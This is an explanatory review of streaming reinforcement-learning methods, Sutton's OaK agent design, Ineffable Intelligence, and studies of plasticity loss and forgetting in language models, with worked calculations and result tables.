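A later version of the paper covers 58 Atari games and 50 control tasks. It replaces the limit on overshooting with a new optimiser, which uses a slowly fading running maximum to bound how far an update moves the weights. The table gives median scores, where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the best result any compared method achieved on the task. The Stream-X entries are Stream-SARSA, a relative of Stream-Q, and Stream-RAC, a relative of Stream-AC.

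| Type of method | Atari | Control tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Stream-X | 0.975 | 0.519 |
| Stored data and batches | 0.662 (DQN) | 1.0 (better of SAC and PPO on each task) |
| Same batch methods, one step at a time | below 0.001 (DQN) | 0.044 (SAC), 0.072 (PPO) |
| Classic streaming method | 0.148 | 0.003 |

The streaming methods in the bottom two rows used the best of 30 settings for each task, while each Stream-X algorithm used one setting for all tasks. The stream barrier is therefore real, and Stream-X overcomes it.

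Whether streaming has caught up with replay is less clear. On the control tasks, Stream-RAC reached only about half the score of the better of two stored-data methods, though choosing the better one after the fact favors the stored-data side. On Atari, Stream-SARSA beat DQN comfortably, but DQN is more than ten years old, and later agents with replay buffers play far better.

### A formula from 1967

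The 2024 limit guards against updates that are too large but does nothing about those that are too small. Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, a paper that Sutton co-wrote, address both by choosing how much the prediction should change and then working backwards to the step size. They adapt a formula that the engineers Nagumo and Noda published in 1967 for simple linear systems:

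step size = η / (sum of the squared gradients)

The gradient of a weight is how much the prediction changes when that weight changes slightly, and η is the fraction of the error to remove.

Suppose the delivery robot's estimate is 4, the target is 6 and η is 0.5. The error is 2, so the estimate should rise by 1. The network has two weights with gradients of 3 and 1. Their squares add up to 10, so the step size is 0.5 / 10 = 0.05. The first weight rises by 0.05 × 2 × 3 = 0.3 and the second by 0.1, which raises the estimate by 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1. If the gradients were 0.3 and 0.1 instead, the step size would be 5, the weights would rise by 3 and 1, and the estimate would again rise by 1.

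In a deep network the formula is only approximate, because gradients change as the weights move. Sharifnassab and colleagues measured value updates without eligibility traces on three simulated robots, and about 98% of the updates changed the prediction by between 0.88 and 1.07 times the intended amount. The policy has no target, so they instead fix the typical change in the probability of the chosen action at about 5% per update. The full method adds eligibility traces and Adam's rescaling of gradients.

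It beat Stream-AC on the robots in the table, which gives average scores over 30 runs after 5 million steps. The last column gives SAC's score after the same total computation instead of the same number of steps.

| Simulated robot | Intentional updates | Stream-AC | SAC, equal computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,513 | 4,898 | 144 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,064 | 4,830 | 1,383 |
| Hopper | 2,254 | 2,113 | 302 |
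| Humanoid | 6,227 | 4,920 | 402 |

The new rule also depends less on reward scaling. Without it, Stream-AC's score on the ant fell to 558, while the new method still scored 5,423. But the new method needs normalised observations too, and without them its humanoid score fell to 718.

The small-gradient case above shows the main weakness. The weights had to move ten times as far to produce the same change in one prediction, which would also change any other prediction that depends strongly on them and so could cause forgetting. The researchers tried a safeguard that limits such large moves, but it did not improve scores on their tasks. They suggest learning η during the run with a method descended from IDBD. A second weakness is that the policy's step size depends on which action the agent happened to take, which can favour a worse action over a better one. The resulting updates had almost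 exactly the same direction as ordinary ones on the humanoid, but agreed with them much less well on the ant.

### What streaming saves

Sharifnassab and colleagues estimated the compute needed for one update by counting arithmetic operations per weight, assuming that all the networks are about the same size. For each example, a network uses about two operations per weight to make a prediction, four to compute gradients and one to add the gradients to a batch total. SAC uses batches of 256 examples, so each network it trains takes 7 × 256 = 1,792 operations per weight, plus 11 for Adam. SAC trains three networks and uses two more only for predictions, for a total of 6,433. The streaming method processes one example with two networks, for a total of 46. One SAC update therefore takes about 140 times as many operations.

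SAC processes 256 examples per step, however, so it uses only about 25 operations per weight for each example, roughly half the streaming method's 46. The streaming method does less computation per step only because it processes one example at a time.

The last column of the table needs the same caution. With the computation used for 5 million streaming updates, SAC completes only about 36,000 steps, by which point it has barely begun to learn. That comparison suits a simulator, where experience is quick to collect and computation is the limit. A physical robot making 20 decisions a second would collect 36,000 steps in half an hour but need almost three days for 5 million. If it has enough computing power, it may do better to store and reuse its experience.

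Streaming's clearest advantage is that it uses less memory. Elsayed and colleagues trained an agent on a microcontroller, a small chip like those in household appliances, to play Pong. Everything the agent carried from one step to the next, including its weights, took up about 70 kilobytes. A buffer of a million of its 32-by-32-pixel images would need about a gigabyte, some 15,000 times as much. The memory saving is relevant to Oak Lab's goal of running on 20 watts, although a network for Pong is tiny.

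### Learning more from each moment

A streaming agent can learn from each observation only once, and the error in its value estimate is a single number. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues, February 2026) gives the agent more to learn from by training its network to predict its own internal representation of each of the next five observations, given the current one and the actions taken. To do this well, the network must represent whatever determines how the game unfolds, even when there is no reward.

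Adding this prediction task to Stream-Q lowered its score from 0.23 to 0.13 after 40 million frames on 26 Atari games. The scores are averages over the middle half of all runs, where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. Nilaksh and colleagues found that the prediction task and the value updates often pushed shared weights in opposite directions, so they removed from each prediction update the part that lay along the value update. For example, if the value update points along the first of two weights, a prediction update of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Because consecutive frames are so alike, they used the same operation to remove what each prediction update had in common with recent ones. Stream-Q's score then rose to 0.37.

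By 100 million frames, the extra task had raised Stream-Q from 0.44 to 0.56 and a streaming version of DQN from 0.32 to 0.51. QRC, another recent streaming method, gained the most, rising from 0.03 to 0.80. It had barely learned on Atari without the extra task, so its large gain partly reflects a weak starting point.

The researchers attribute the improvement to richer representations. The effective rank of the representation rose from 43 to 1,257 for QRC and roughly doubled for Stream-Q. But effective rank can't be the whole explanation, because streaming DQN's score also improved while its effective rank hardly changed, from 519 to 527.

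The setting is also less strict than Oak Lab's, because the agents keep the five most recent states and some use a target network. Storage alone doesn't account for the gains. At 40 million frames, an ordinary five-step replay buffer raised streaming DQN's score only from 0.12 to 0.13, compared with 0.22 with the prediction task. The prediction task also slows each step, which offsets some of the computation that streaming saves.

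Nilaksh and colleagues describe existing streaming methods as severely wasteful of data, whereas Elsayed and colleagues say theirs match batch methods. The difference depends partly on which batch method is used for comparison. Stream-AC performs well compared with PPO, which discards its data after a few passes, but less well compared with SAC, which reuses data from a large buffer.

### A gradual fix or a new idea?

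Sparse initialisation and data scaling are tweaks by the earlier definition. The limit on overshooting and the 1967 formula change how far weights move, so strictly they are new algorithms. But both work with backpropagation and ordinary networks, and a programmer could add either to existing code in a few lines. The prediction task adds a second training objective. Together, these changes removed a failure that had looked fundamental without thoroughly reworking deep learning, which favours the incremental view.

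Defenders of the new-algorithms view can answer that learning stably from a stream is only the first requirement. Sutton evidently agrees, since he called for fundamentally new ideas three months after the April paper appeared. A replay buffer also protects old knowledge by retraining on it, and a streaming agent lacks that protection. The Atari games hardly test whether an agent retains old knowledge, because an agent that plays the same game for weeks keeps meeting the same situations.

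### How long the runs last

The longest runs are long for the field. A full Atari run of 200 million frames is about 39 days of play, and 20 million steps on a simulated robot are about 12 days at 20 decisions a second. But the agents spend that time on one task, usually with rules that never change. They also rely on knowing how long the run will be. Stream-Q, for example, starts by acting at random and reduces its random actions to 1% over a set fraction of the run. An agent that learns for life could not plan this schedule in advance.

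Elsayed and colleagues also ran a physical robot with eight joints for 11 hours while it learned from camera images to follow a heading under changing conditions. A frozen, pretrained vision network processed the images, and only the later layers learned from the stream. This is encouraging for real-world use, but the robot still relied on design-time training as well as run-time learning.

Another test with the simulated ant comes closest to covering both forgetting and loss of plasticity. The floor's friction alternated between 2 and 0.02 every 2 million steps for 20 million steps, so the ant experienced each friction level five times. Across 60 runs, Stream-AC recovered after the changes and kept improving as each level recurred. SAC did not do this with any of seven buffer sizes from one step to a million. Old data may be part of the reason, since a million-step buffer holds some experience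 of the previous friction level throughout the first half of each period. Smaller buffers helped somewhat, but not consistently.

This is good evidence that a streaming agent can keep adapting for longer than PPO or SAC, but it doesn't show whether the ant remembers. A good score on the slippery floor could mean that the ant kept its old gait or that it quickly learned a new one. To tell which, researchers would have to test the ant each time it returns to that floor, before it makes any updates, and compare its recovery with that of a newly initialised ant. None of the three studies reports such a test. Elsayed and colleagues tracked silent units, effective rank and weight growth over 30 million steps, but they caution that these measurements do not establish that an agent can still learn something new.

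## Proposed designs: OaK and other agents that learn from experience

The streaming agents in those experiments learn which actions lead to reward, but most of them don't learn how their world works. Sutton thinks an intelligent agent needs both kinds of knowledge and must also invent its own concepts. OaK, short for Options and Knowledge, is his design for such an agent. Nobody has built it at scale, and Sutton's explanation for this bears on whether new learning algorithms are necessary.

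### Options and their models

*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) set out the twelve-step research programme that OaK grew out of. Its basic agent combines the policies and value functions of ordinary reinforcement learning with a perception component, which turns observations into a state (the agent's summary of its situation), and a transition model, which predicts what will happen next. All four parts keep learning from the latest experience, with no separate training period. Planning runs in the background because the agent often has to act before it has finished planning.

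A model that predicts only the next instant is of little use for long plans. A robot that makes 20 decisions a second would need 200 predictions to imagine a ten-second walk, and each prediction would add error. OaK therefore plans with options, which Sutton introduced with Doina Precup and Satinder Singh in 1999. An option consists of a policy and a rule for when to stop, called a termination condition. For example, an option for opening a door combines a way of moving the arm with a rule to stop once the door is open.

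A model of an option predicts the state in which the option will end and the total reward the agent will collect on the way. These models are the "knowledge" in OaK's name. In a lecture at MIT, Sutton defined knowledge as "a belief about options" (*Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, The Tech, 2026).

### From a feature to a plan

*The Era of Experience* (2025), a set of study notes on OaK, uses the example of an agent that learns to open a door. Suppose an office robot loses 1 point of reward for every second a delivery takes and gains 20 points when it delivers. The five steps in the NeurIPS abstract would then work like this:

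1. **Feature.** The robot combines signals it already has, such as a dark gap beside a door frame, into a new number that is near 1 when the door is open and near 0 when it is shut. Nobody has told it what a door is. The feature ranks highly because it helps the robot predict reward.
2. **Subproblem.** The robot sets itself the task of making the feature high. It scores each attempt by the ordinary reward collected plus a bonus of, say, 10 if the door ends up open. Turning the handle takes 6 seconds and scores 4. Ramming the door takes 3 seconds but costs 5 points in damage, so it scores 2.
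3. **Option.** By practising, the robot learns a policy for turning the handle and a rule to stop when the door is open.
4. **Model.** It learns that this option, started in front of the shut door, ends with the door open and costs about 6 points.
5. **Plan.** The robot has a parcel for a room across the hallway. Opening the door costs 6 points and crossing the hallway costs 4, so this route is worth 20 − 10 = 10. Going round through the next office takes 15 seconds and is worth 5. The robot chooses the door after a few predictions instead of hundreds.

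In the second step, the ordinary reward counts towards the score, so the robot doesn't learn to open doors by breaking them. Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski call subproblems scored this way reward-respecting. At MIT, Sutton illustrated the step with a video of a baby moving from toy to toy, trying to make a sound happen again. He argued that an agent has to set such problems for itself because its designers can't anticipate all of them.

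### How the loop corrects itself

Suppose the hinges rust and the door now takes 16 seconds to open. The model predicted 6, so with a step size of 0.1 its estimate rises to 7 after the first slow opening and to 11.2 after the seventh. The door route is then worth 20 − 15.2 = 4.8, less than the 5 points for going round, so the robot changes its route without anyone having to notice the fault or correct its knowledge.

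The agent uses prediction errors to correct its models, and usefulness in planning to decide which ones to keep. If an option's model never helps with planning, Sutton and colleagues would have the agent delete the model, the option and the subproblem, then replace them with ones built on a different feature. The agent also keeps ranking its features by how much they help.

Once the robot in the door example starts going round, it stops opening the door. If someone oils the hinges, its estimate stays at 11.2 until it happens to try the door again. The robot therefore has to explore, which means giving up some reward. The Alberta Plan includes exploration in its ninth step but doesn't settle how an agent should do it. The usefulness test can also make an agent discard something it will need later. For example, a robot might delete its option for using the fire exit after years without a fire.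 Continual backpropagation has a similar weakness, since its utility measure is higher for recently active units.

Nothing in this loop corrects the reward. If the robot loses no points for blocking a corridor, it can know the building perfectly and still get in people's way. People would have to change the reward to fix that.

### What is done and what has to wait

In his 2025 keynote on OaK, Sutton listed eight jobs that the agent must do in parallel: learn a policy and value function, generate features, rank them, pose subproblems, solve them, learn models of the resulting options, plan, and track how useful everything is. He sorted the jobs into those that seem done, those that would be done if continual deep learning and meta-learning worked, those with many ideas but no specific proposal, and those that look easy but must wait for the rest.

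At MIT he said the two main gaps were reliable continual learning, which the field has needed for 40 years, and a way to generate new features from existing ones. According to The Tech, he called the lack of continual learning "the principal reason" he can't show large-scale examples of OaK. Even so, he thought the core of a finished agent could fit into about five pages of code.

The Alberta Plan puts these problems first:

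| Steps | What researchers would build |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A learner that sets a step size for each input, then one that also finds new features |
| 3–6 | The same abilities for predicting over time and choosing actions, in tasks that never end |
| 7–9 | Planning with a learned model, including a first full prototype that predicts one step ahead |
| 10 | Subproblems, options and models of options |
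| 11 | Oak, which also judges and replaces its own features, options and models |
| 12 | An agent that makes a person or another agent more capable |

IDBD belongs to the first step, and continual backpropagation is an attempt at the second. Sutton told Sequoia Capital's hosts that the second step is almost the most important because it makes everything else possible. Oak Lab has not yet combined the two methods, so four years into the plan, which was meant to take five to ten, the plan's lead author is still working on the first two steps. The plan allows for work on several steps at once and describes its last steps as the least concrete.

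A design like OaK can be evidence that a goal makes sense. It shows how an agent could state knowledge in a form that it can check for itself, which answers the objection that only people can keep a machine's knowledge correct. Writing out the design also shows what it depends on. But only a running agent can show whether the loop is stable or drifts, because replacing a feature also changes the subproblem, option and model built on it, so each part has to learn while other parts keep changing.

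OaK's need for continual learning also does not prove that it needs new learning rules. An engineer could try building it with a replay buffer, weight decay and ordinary backpropagation. This would go against Sutton's strong preference for processing each event as it occurs, but would be compatible with the definitions of options and models. If a serious attempt failed, that would be better evidence that new algorithms are needed than the design itself.

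### A trillion weights on 20 watts

Oak Lab's energy goal is also a design target. Javed concedes that it is impossible with current technology, but he told Sequoia's hosts that the right algorithms could make it possible in five to ten years. Sutton calculated that if computing improves twofold every 18 months, ten years brings 6.7 doublings, or a factor of about 100. A system that needs 20 watts in ten years would need 2,000 watts today. When Alfred Lin asked whether they could do it with 2,000 watts, Javed said he thought they could be more efficient than that even now.

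The calculation is right for ten years but not for five. Five years would bring only a tenfold improvement, so the system would have to run on 200 watts today. The calculation also relies on Moore's law, which describes the number of transistors on a chip rather than energy use per operation. If energy efficiency doubled every two and a half years instead, it would improve by a factor of 16 in ten years, and today's system would have to run on 320 watts.

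Moving data may be a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. The memory in AI chips uses roughly 4 trillionths of a joule to move one bit. With IDBD's step sizes and traces, a trillion weights take up about 12 terabytes, so updating every weight once, which means reading and rewriting all that data, would use about 770 joules. On 2,000 watts, an agent could make 2.6 such updates a second, too few for a robot that makes 20 decisions a second. On 20 watts, one update would take 38 seconds with today's memory.

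This estimate assumes that every update changes every weight, which IDBD doesn't require. If a weight's input is 0, the weight, its step size and its trace all stay the same, so the agent can skip them. A network with only 1% of its weights active at once would need about a hundredth of the energy. The goal therefore depends on a very sparse network as well as better hardware. The only published IDBD results are for small problems. Oak Lab says its methods need orders of magnitude less computing and energy than today's approach, according to The Next Web. The lab could test this now by measuring the power a much smaller agent uses while it learns.

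### Agents that already learn a model

Sutton told Sequoia's hosts that the field has no examples of learning a model and then planning with it, though he acknowledged that someone might find a counterexample. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, already had the rules of Go, and a theorem-proving program already has a model of what each step of a proof does.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) credits Dyna, an algorithm Sutton published in 1990, with letting agents learn models of their world and plan with them. It cites MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, alongside Dyna.

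MuZero learns to play games without being given the rules. It learns to turn the screen or board into an internal state, predict the next state and reward after a move, and estimate a state's value and the best moves from it. Before each move, it uses these predictions to search through possible continuations. It matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi, and it also learned to play Atari games.

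Dreamer, a series of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learns a similar model from images and improves its policy by practising on imagined sequences, typically 15 steps long. This counts as planning by Sutton and colleagues' definition, which is using a model to imagine outcomes and then improving the policy and values accordingly. The third version of Dreamer used the same settings for more than 150 tasks and learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations.

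Javed narrowed Sutton's claim, adding "At least not with self-discovered abstractions." He contrasted models of the next second or millisecond with the more abstract models people use.

| | MuZero | Dreamer | OaK, as designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent learns | Internal states, one-step model, policy, values | Internal states, one-step model, policy, values | Features, options, option models, policies, values |
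| How it plans | Searches ahead before each move | Practises on imagined sequences | Improves its policies and values in the background |
| What designers supply | Actions, length of a step, reward, search method | Actions, length of a step, reward, length of imagined sequences | Basic actions, reward, methods for creating everything else |
| Stored experience | Replay buffer | Replay buffer | Processes events as they occur |

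MuZero and Dreamer discovered their own abstractions in the form of internal states, so Javed's wording is still too broad. His claim is accurate for abstractions in time, because the designers of both systems fix how far ahead each prediction reaches. Designers can also supply subgoals, as in Minecraft, where Dreamer received a reward for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond.

Director, a 2022 extension of Dreamer, comes closer to a counterexample. One part chooses goals from the agent's learned internal states and another learns to reach them, which is a form of self-discovered subproblem. But its designers fixed the interval between goals at eight steps, and its model still predicts one step at a time. OaK would instead learn when each skill should end and predict the skill's result in one jump.

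The remaining gap is narrower than Sutton suggested, and it lies in what agents learn rather than in how their weights change. MuZero, Dreamer and Director all train ordinary networks by backpropagation on stored experience. Their success shows that existing methods can learn useful models, at least while the agent trains on one task at a time, but not that those methods could keep a model accurate for years from a single stream of experience.

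### Silver and the era of experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and was once Sutton's student, agrees with him that the next advances must come from agents' own experience. In a 2025 paper, they argue that human data are running out in fields such as mathematics and coding, and that an agent trained only to imitate people can't discover what people don't know.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that achieved a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. This is strong evidence for learning by trial and error, but not for continual learning in an open-ended world, because AlphaProof could check every proof perfectly and did this learning before it was put to use.

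Silver and Sutton want to extend the approach to agents that learn from one long stream of experience and receive rewards that measure real consequences. A health assistant could combine a user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps into a reward, then adjust the formula when the user is unhappy with the results. This partly addresses the problem of the office robot and the blocked corridor, since people can correct the reward over time. Silver and Sutton concede that this doesn't guarantee that an agent's goals will match what people want, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

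The paper's position on algorithms is hard to reconcile with Sutton's July 2026 statement. It calls today's technology, "with appropriately chosen algorithms", a "sufficiently powerful foundation" for these breakthroughs. Fifteen months later, Sutton wrote that deep-learning methods need a thorough reworking before they can provide "a solid foundation", as The Decoder quotes him. The paper does ask for new ways to explore, model the world and reason over long periods, but its list leaves out forgetting and loss of plasticity. It also defines reinforcement learning broadly enough to include adapting in context without changing the weights, so a frozen language model that adapts to feedback in its context already qualifies.

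### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left DeepMind and became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, in January 2026. In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026). Three of the six new cofounders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that beat top players of the video game StarCraft II. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will run on Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors at Google Cloud. Its approach to computing is therefore the opposite of Oak Lab's 20-watt approach.

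It is unclear whether Ineffable holds a third position in the dispute, that intelligence must come from experience but today's deep reinforcement learning can produce it at a large enough scale. Fortune's summary of Kahn's article describes the company as using "the same methods" as DeepMind's game-playing systems, but this is a journalist's description. Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company, writes on its *Ineffable Intelligence* page that "the world's most powerful reinforcement learning algorithms" will drive the system, but doesn't specify whether those algorithms already exist.

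Silver's record suggests that he expects algorithms to improve. *DeepMind built an AI that invents*, a commentary on his work, reports him saying in an interview that DeepMind used reinforcement learning to discover a reinforcement learning algorithm that outperformed those designed by people. Such an update rule would count as new under the earlier definition, even though a machine running on ordinary deep learning found it. If Ineffable takes this route, it may agree with Sutton that better algorithms matter but disagree that people need to rethink deep learning to get them. Its public statements are too few to establish this, and they don't show that it expects existing methods to be enough.

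The clearer difference between Ineffable and Oak Lab is over simulators. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, the investors who also interviewed Sutton and Javed, describe an agent that learns with no pre-training and no imitation, "in a world built to teach it". Javed objects that people must build such worlds and keep repairing them. Silver and Sutton also observed in their paper that earlier agents trained in simulators never moved from simulation to open-ended reality. However, Sutton would let agents start with knowledge copied from others, while Huang and Lin describe a system that uses no human data.

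If Ineffable trained a broadly capable agent in simulators using ordinary deep reinforcement learning, that would be strong evidence that creating intelligence doesn't require new algorithms. It would not show whether the agent could maintain that intelligence after release, because training in a simulator takes place at design time. No such result is available yet. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found no paper, demonstration or benchmark from Ineffable, and its median forecast for a first public technical result is November 2027.

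## Experiments on language models: size, forgetting and gradual fixes

OaK and Ineffable's agent don't yet exist at scale, but large language models do, so researchers can use them to test whether size and modest repairs are enough. The results on forgetting mostly favour the incremental view. With careful training, a model can learn one or two new subjects and lose little of what it knew. Larger models keep their plasticity for longer, but it still declines. Few of these tests run long enough to show what would happen to a model that learned for years.

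### Plasticity loss and model size

The most direct test of scale is *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, which the AI company Zyphra published in June 2026. Its lead author, J. Fernando Hernandez-Garcia, co-wrote the 2024 *Nature* study of plasticity loss. The researchers trained eight transformers of the same basic design, with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the table that converts words into numbers.

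Each model trained on 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English, then on 5 billion each of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian. It then started again with fresh English text, for up to 48 cycles. After each cycle, the researchers copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and discarded it. The original never trained on Vietnamese, which belongs to a different language family from the other eight, so this tested how well the model could learn something new. The score was the area under the curve of the copy's prediction error during this training, which is smaller when the copy learns faster.

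The two smallest models got worse at learning Vietnamese straight after the first cycle. Larger ones improved for a while, since training on other languages helped, and the largest reduced its area by more than 1.5%. Eventually every model's trend reversed. The researchers took this turning point as the onset of plasticity loss and fitted a power law to it:

onset = 0.000013 × (number of weights)^0.8269

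Onset here is a count of 5-billion-token blocks, each in one language. The table compares the measured onsets with the formula's.

| Weights | Measured onset | Onset from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 4 |
| 12 million | 6 | 9 |
| 27 million | 16 | 19 |
| 39 million | 18 | 25 |
| 53 million | 54 | 32 |
| 83 million | 54 | 46 |
| 106 million | 62 | 56 |
| 314 million | 118 | 138 |

Because the exponent is below 1, the number of training tokens before the turning point grows more slowly than model size. A model with ten times as many weights can train on about 6.7 (10^0.8269) times as many tokens before its turning point, and a model with a hundred times as many weights can train on about 45 times as many. Each tenfold increase in size therefore reduces the number of tokens per weight before the turning point by about a third.

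The exponent is uncertain, however. Its standard error is 0.10, and with only eight models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.58 to 1.08. A tenfold increase in size could therefore multiply the delay by about 4 to 12, so the data don't rule out a delay proportional to size. Models of every size tested eventually declined.

The decline was also mild at first. The turning point is where further training stops helping, but a model can still learn well after it. The 27-million-weight model reached its turning point after about 80 billion tokens, but it didn't learn Vietnamese worse than after its first cycle until 320 billion.

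The researchers then trained the three smallest models on a shuffled mixture of all eight languages. These models lost plasticity too, although mixing the data slowed the loss in the 27-million-weight model, which took 475 billion tokens to fall below its starting level. This counts against the idea that plasticity loss comes only from artificial, abrupt changes of task.

None of the usual warning signs tracked the decline. In the 53-million-weight model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive, but the 12-million-weight model declined most severely without any such build-up after its fifth cycle. The researchers used an ordinary amount of weight decay and didn't test stronger decay, unit resets or other remedies. The study therefore shows that models of these sizes lose plasticity under standard training, but not that simple fixes would fail.

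*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) also found that larger models lose the ability to learn new skills more slowly. A model with 70 million weights eventually could no longer learn a new skill. Models with 160 million and 410 million weights still could after nearly twice and two and a half times as much training, respectively. Restoring only the attention weights of a model that had stopped learning let it learn again in all five attempts. This fits the earlier finding that resetting hidden units does little for transformers.

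### How far the formula can stretch

The formula predicts onset at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights and at 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Jacob Springer and others reported in 2025 that 1-billion-weight models became harder to fine-tune (train further on narrower material) after more than 2 trillion tokens of pre-training, but they found no consistent effect in 7-billion-weight models at 2 trillion tokens. Both results fit the formula, though Springer's team used ordinary shuffled text.

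Frontier models may have a trillion weights, over 3,000 times as many as the largest model Zyphra tested. At that size, the power-law formula gives about 540 trillion tokens. But the researchers also fitted other curves to the same eight points. A straight line explained 89% of the variation, against 90% for the power law, and gives about 1,800 trillion tokens. A logarithmic curve explained 83% and gives 1.6 trillion, about a thousandth of the straight-line figure.

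The power law seems preferable because it was best at predicting models the researchers left out of the fit, and because the logarithmic curve puts onset for a 7-billion-weight model at 0.9 trillion tokens, which is hard to reconcile with Springer's results. But the models differed in more than size. The smallest model's step size was three times the largest model's, because that worked best for it on a short English test, and larger steps may have hastened its decline. Frontier models also differ from these in design and training. The power law is reasonable for models a few times larger than those tested, but only a guess for the largest frontier models.

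If the guess is roughly right, ordinary pre-training ends well before plasticity loss begins. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites 7 to 20 tokens per weight as the most efficient use of computing power. A trillion-weight model trained on 20 trillion tokens would have used about 4% of what the formula allows. Developers train some small models for much longer, on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, to make them cheap to run. That is over 30 times what the formula allows for a billion weights, so small models are the most likely to have lost some plasticity already.

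### Do larger models forget less?

Plasticity loss takes billions or trillions of tokens to appear, but a language model can forget within a single round of fine-tuning. Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that forgetting has become much less of a problem as models have grown. Developers train language models in very different stages, which would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. In larger networks, tasks interfere with each other less, partly because they push the weights in directions that overlap less. Stephanie Chan of Google DeepMind takes a similar view in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2026), calling forgetting "less of an issue now" and crediting larger models, adapters and replay.

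Direct comparisons of models of different sizes give less clear results. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that a model with 7 billion weights forgot much less than one with 0.5 billion after fine-tuning on translation. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that larger models consistently forgot more. In *RL's Razor* (2025), models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights all had the same trade-off between learning and forgetting. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relation between size and forgetting for most abilities, though smaller models lost more of their ability to cite sources.

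Researchers even disagree about what earlier work found. *RL's Razor* cites a study by Luo and others as evidence that larger models forget less, while *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists the same study as finding that they forget more.

The studies probably conflict partly because they did not hold the same things fixed. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model to use software tools. Two training settings scored 1 point apart on the new task, but the one with larger steps and batches lost 9 points more on earlier abilities. A study that tunes each model only for the new task may therefore be measuring the effect of its training settings rather than of model size.

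Spare capacity also affects how much a model forgets. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits of information per weight, so a model with 6 million weights could hold at most about 3 megabytes. They pre-trained such a model on 100 billion tokens, which left it nearly full. When it then learned more Spanish, its English got worse. A model trained on only 20 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish without this loss. Among models with the same pre-training error, the larger ones forgot less. A large model trained for a very long time may have less spare capacity than a smaller one trained briefly.

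### Mixing old data with new

Replay is the most reliable fix for forgetting, but a company that fine-tunes someone else's model seldom has the original training data. A language model can get around this by writing its own. Marek and colleagues gave a 1-billion-weight Llama model nothing but the marker that opens a text, and it produced passages that resembled pre-training data, such as a report of a medical trial, a history of Cinderella and a Python program. They then fine-tuned the model on the new material while penalising any change in its predictions on these passages:

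total loss = loss on new material + λ × change in predictions on old material

The change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the old model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is", and new training lowers this to 0.6, the change is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.23, with all other words counted as one outcome. With λ at 10, this adds 2.3 to the loss, so gradient descent pushes the prediction back toward 0.9. If the prediction has not changed, the penalty is 0.

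The researchers used this method to teach the Llama model Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, with about 200,000 examples. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge, but the penalty prevented almost all of the loss. The penalty worked equally well with passages from another developer's pre-training data. Training the model to predict those passages instead of using the penalty made it forget more than training on Verilog alone, probably because the passages were also new to it.

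Replay also allowed faster learning, because the researchers could take large steps and still keep most of the old knowledge. Without replay, small steps reduced forgetting but needed many more updates. In their experiments, replay mattered more than model size.

Self-generated replay partly answers Oak Lab's objection to replay buffers, since the model stores no past experience. But it still requires repeated processing of old material and a frozen copy of the model for comparison. The tests were also short. In most, models of up to 46 million weights learned one new task, though in one a tiny model learned four arithmetic and sorting tasks in turn and forgot none of them. *On Understanding of the Dynamics of Model Capacity in Continual Learning* (2025) found that models with 8 million and 134 million weights kept forgetting as more tasks arrived, even with replay.

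### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. LoRA can represent a change to all of them as the product of two matrices, each with 4,096 × 8 numbers, so it trains only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as the layer has weights.

Training only an adapter protects the original model, since removing the adapter restores it exactly. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) makes this point and contrasts it with ordinary fine-tuning, which substantially lowered a 7-billion-weight Llama model's scores on three general tests after it trained on mathematics. But the protection applies only when the adapter is off. In a test by Marek and colleagues on a model with 205 million weights, LoRA, an adapter method, learned less mathematics than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot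 more.

The best recent result combines LoRA with replay. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* added a KL penalty and mixed in a public dataset as a stand-in for the pre-training data. This largely eliminated forgetting without making the model worse at the new task.

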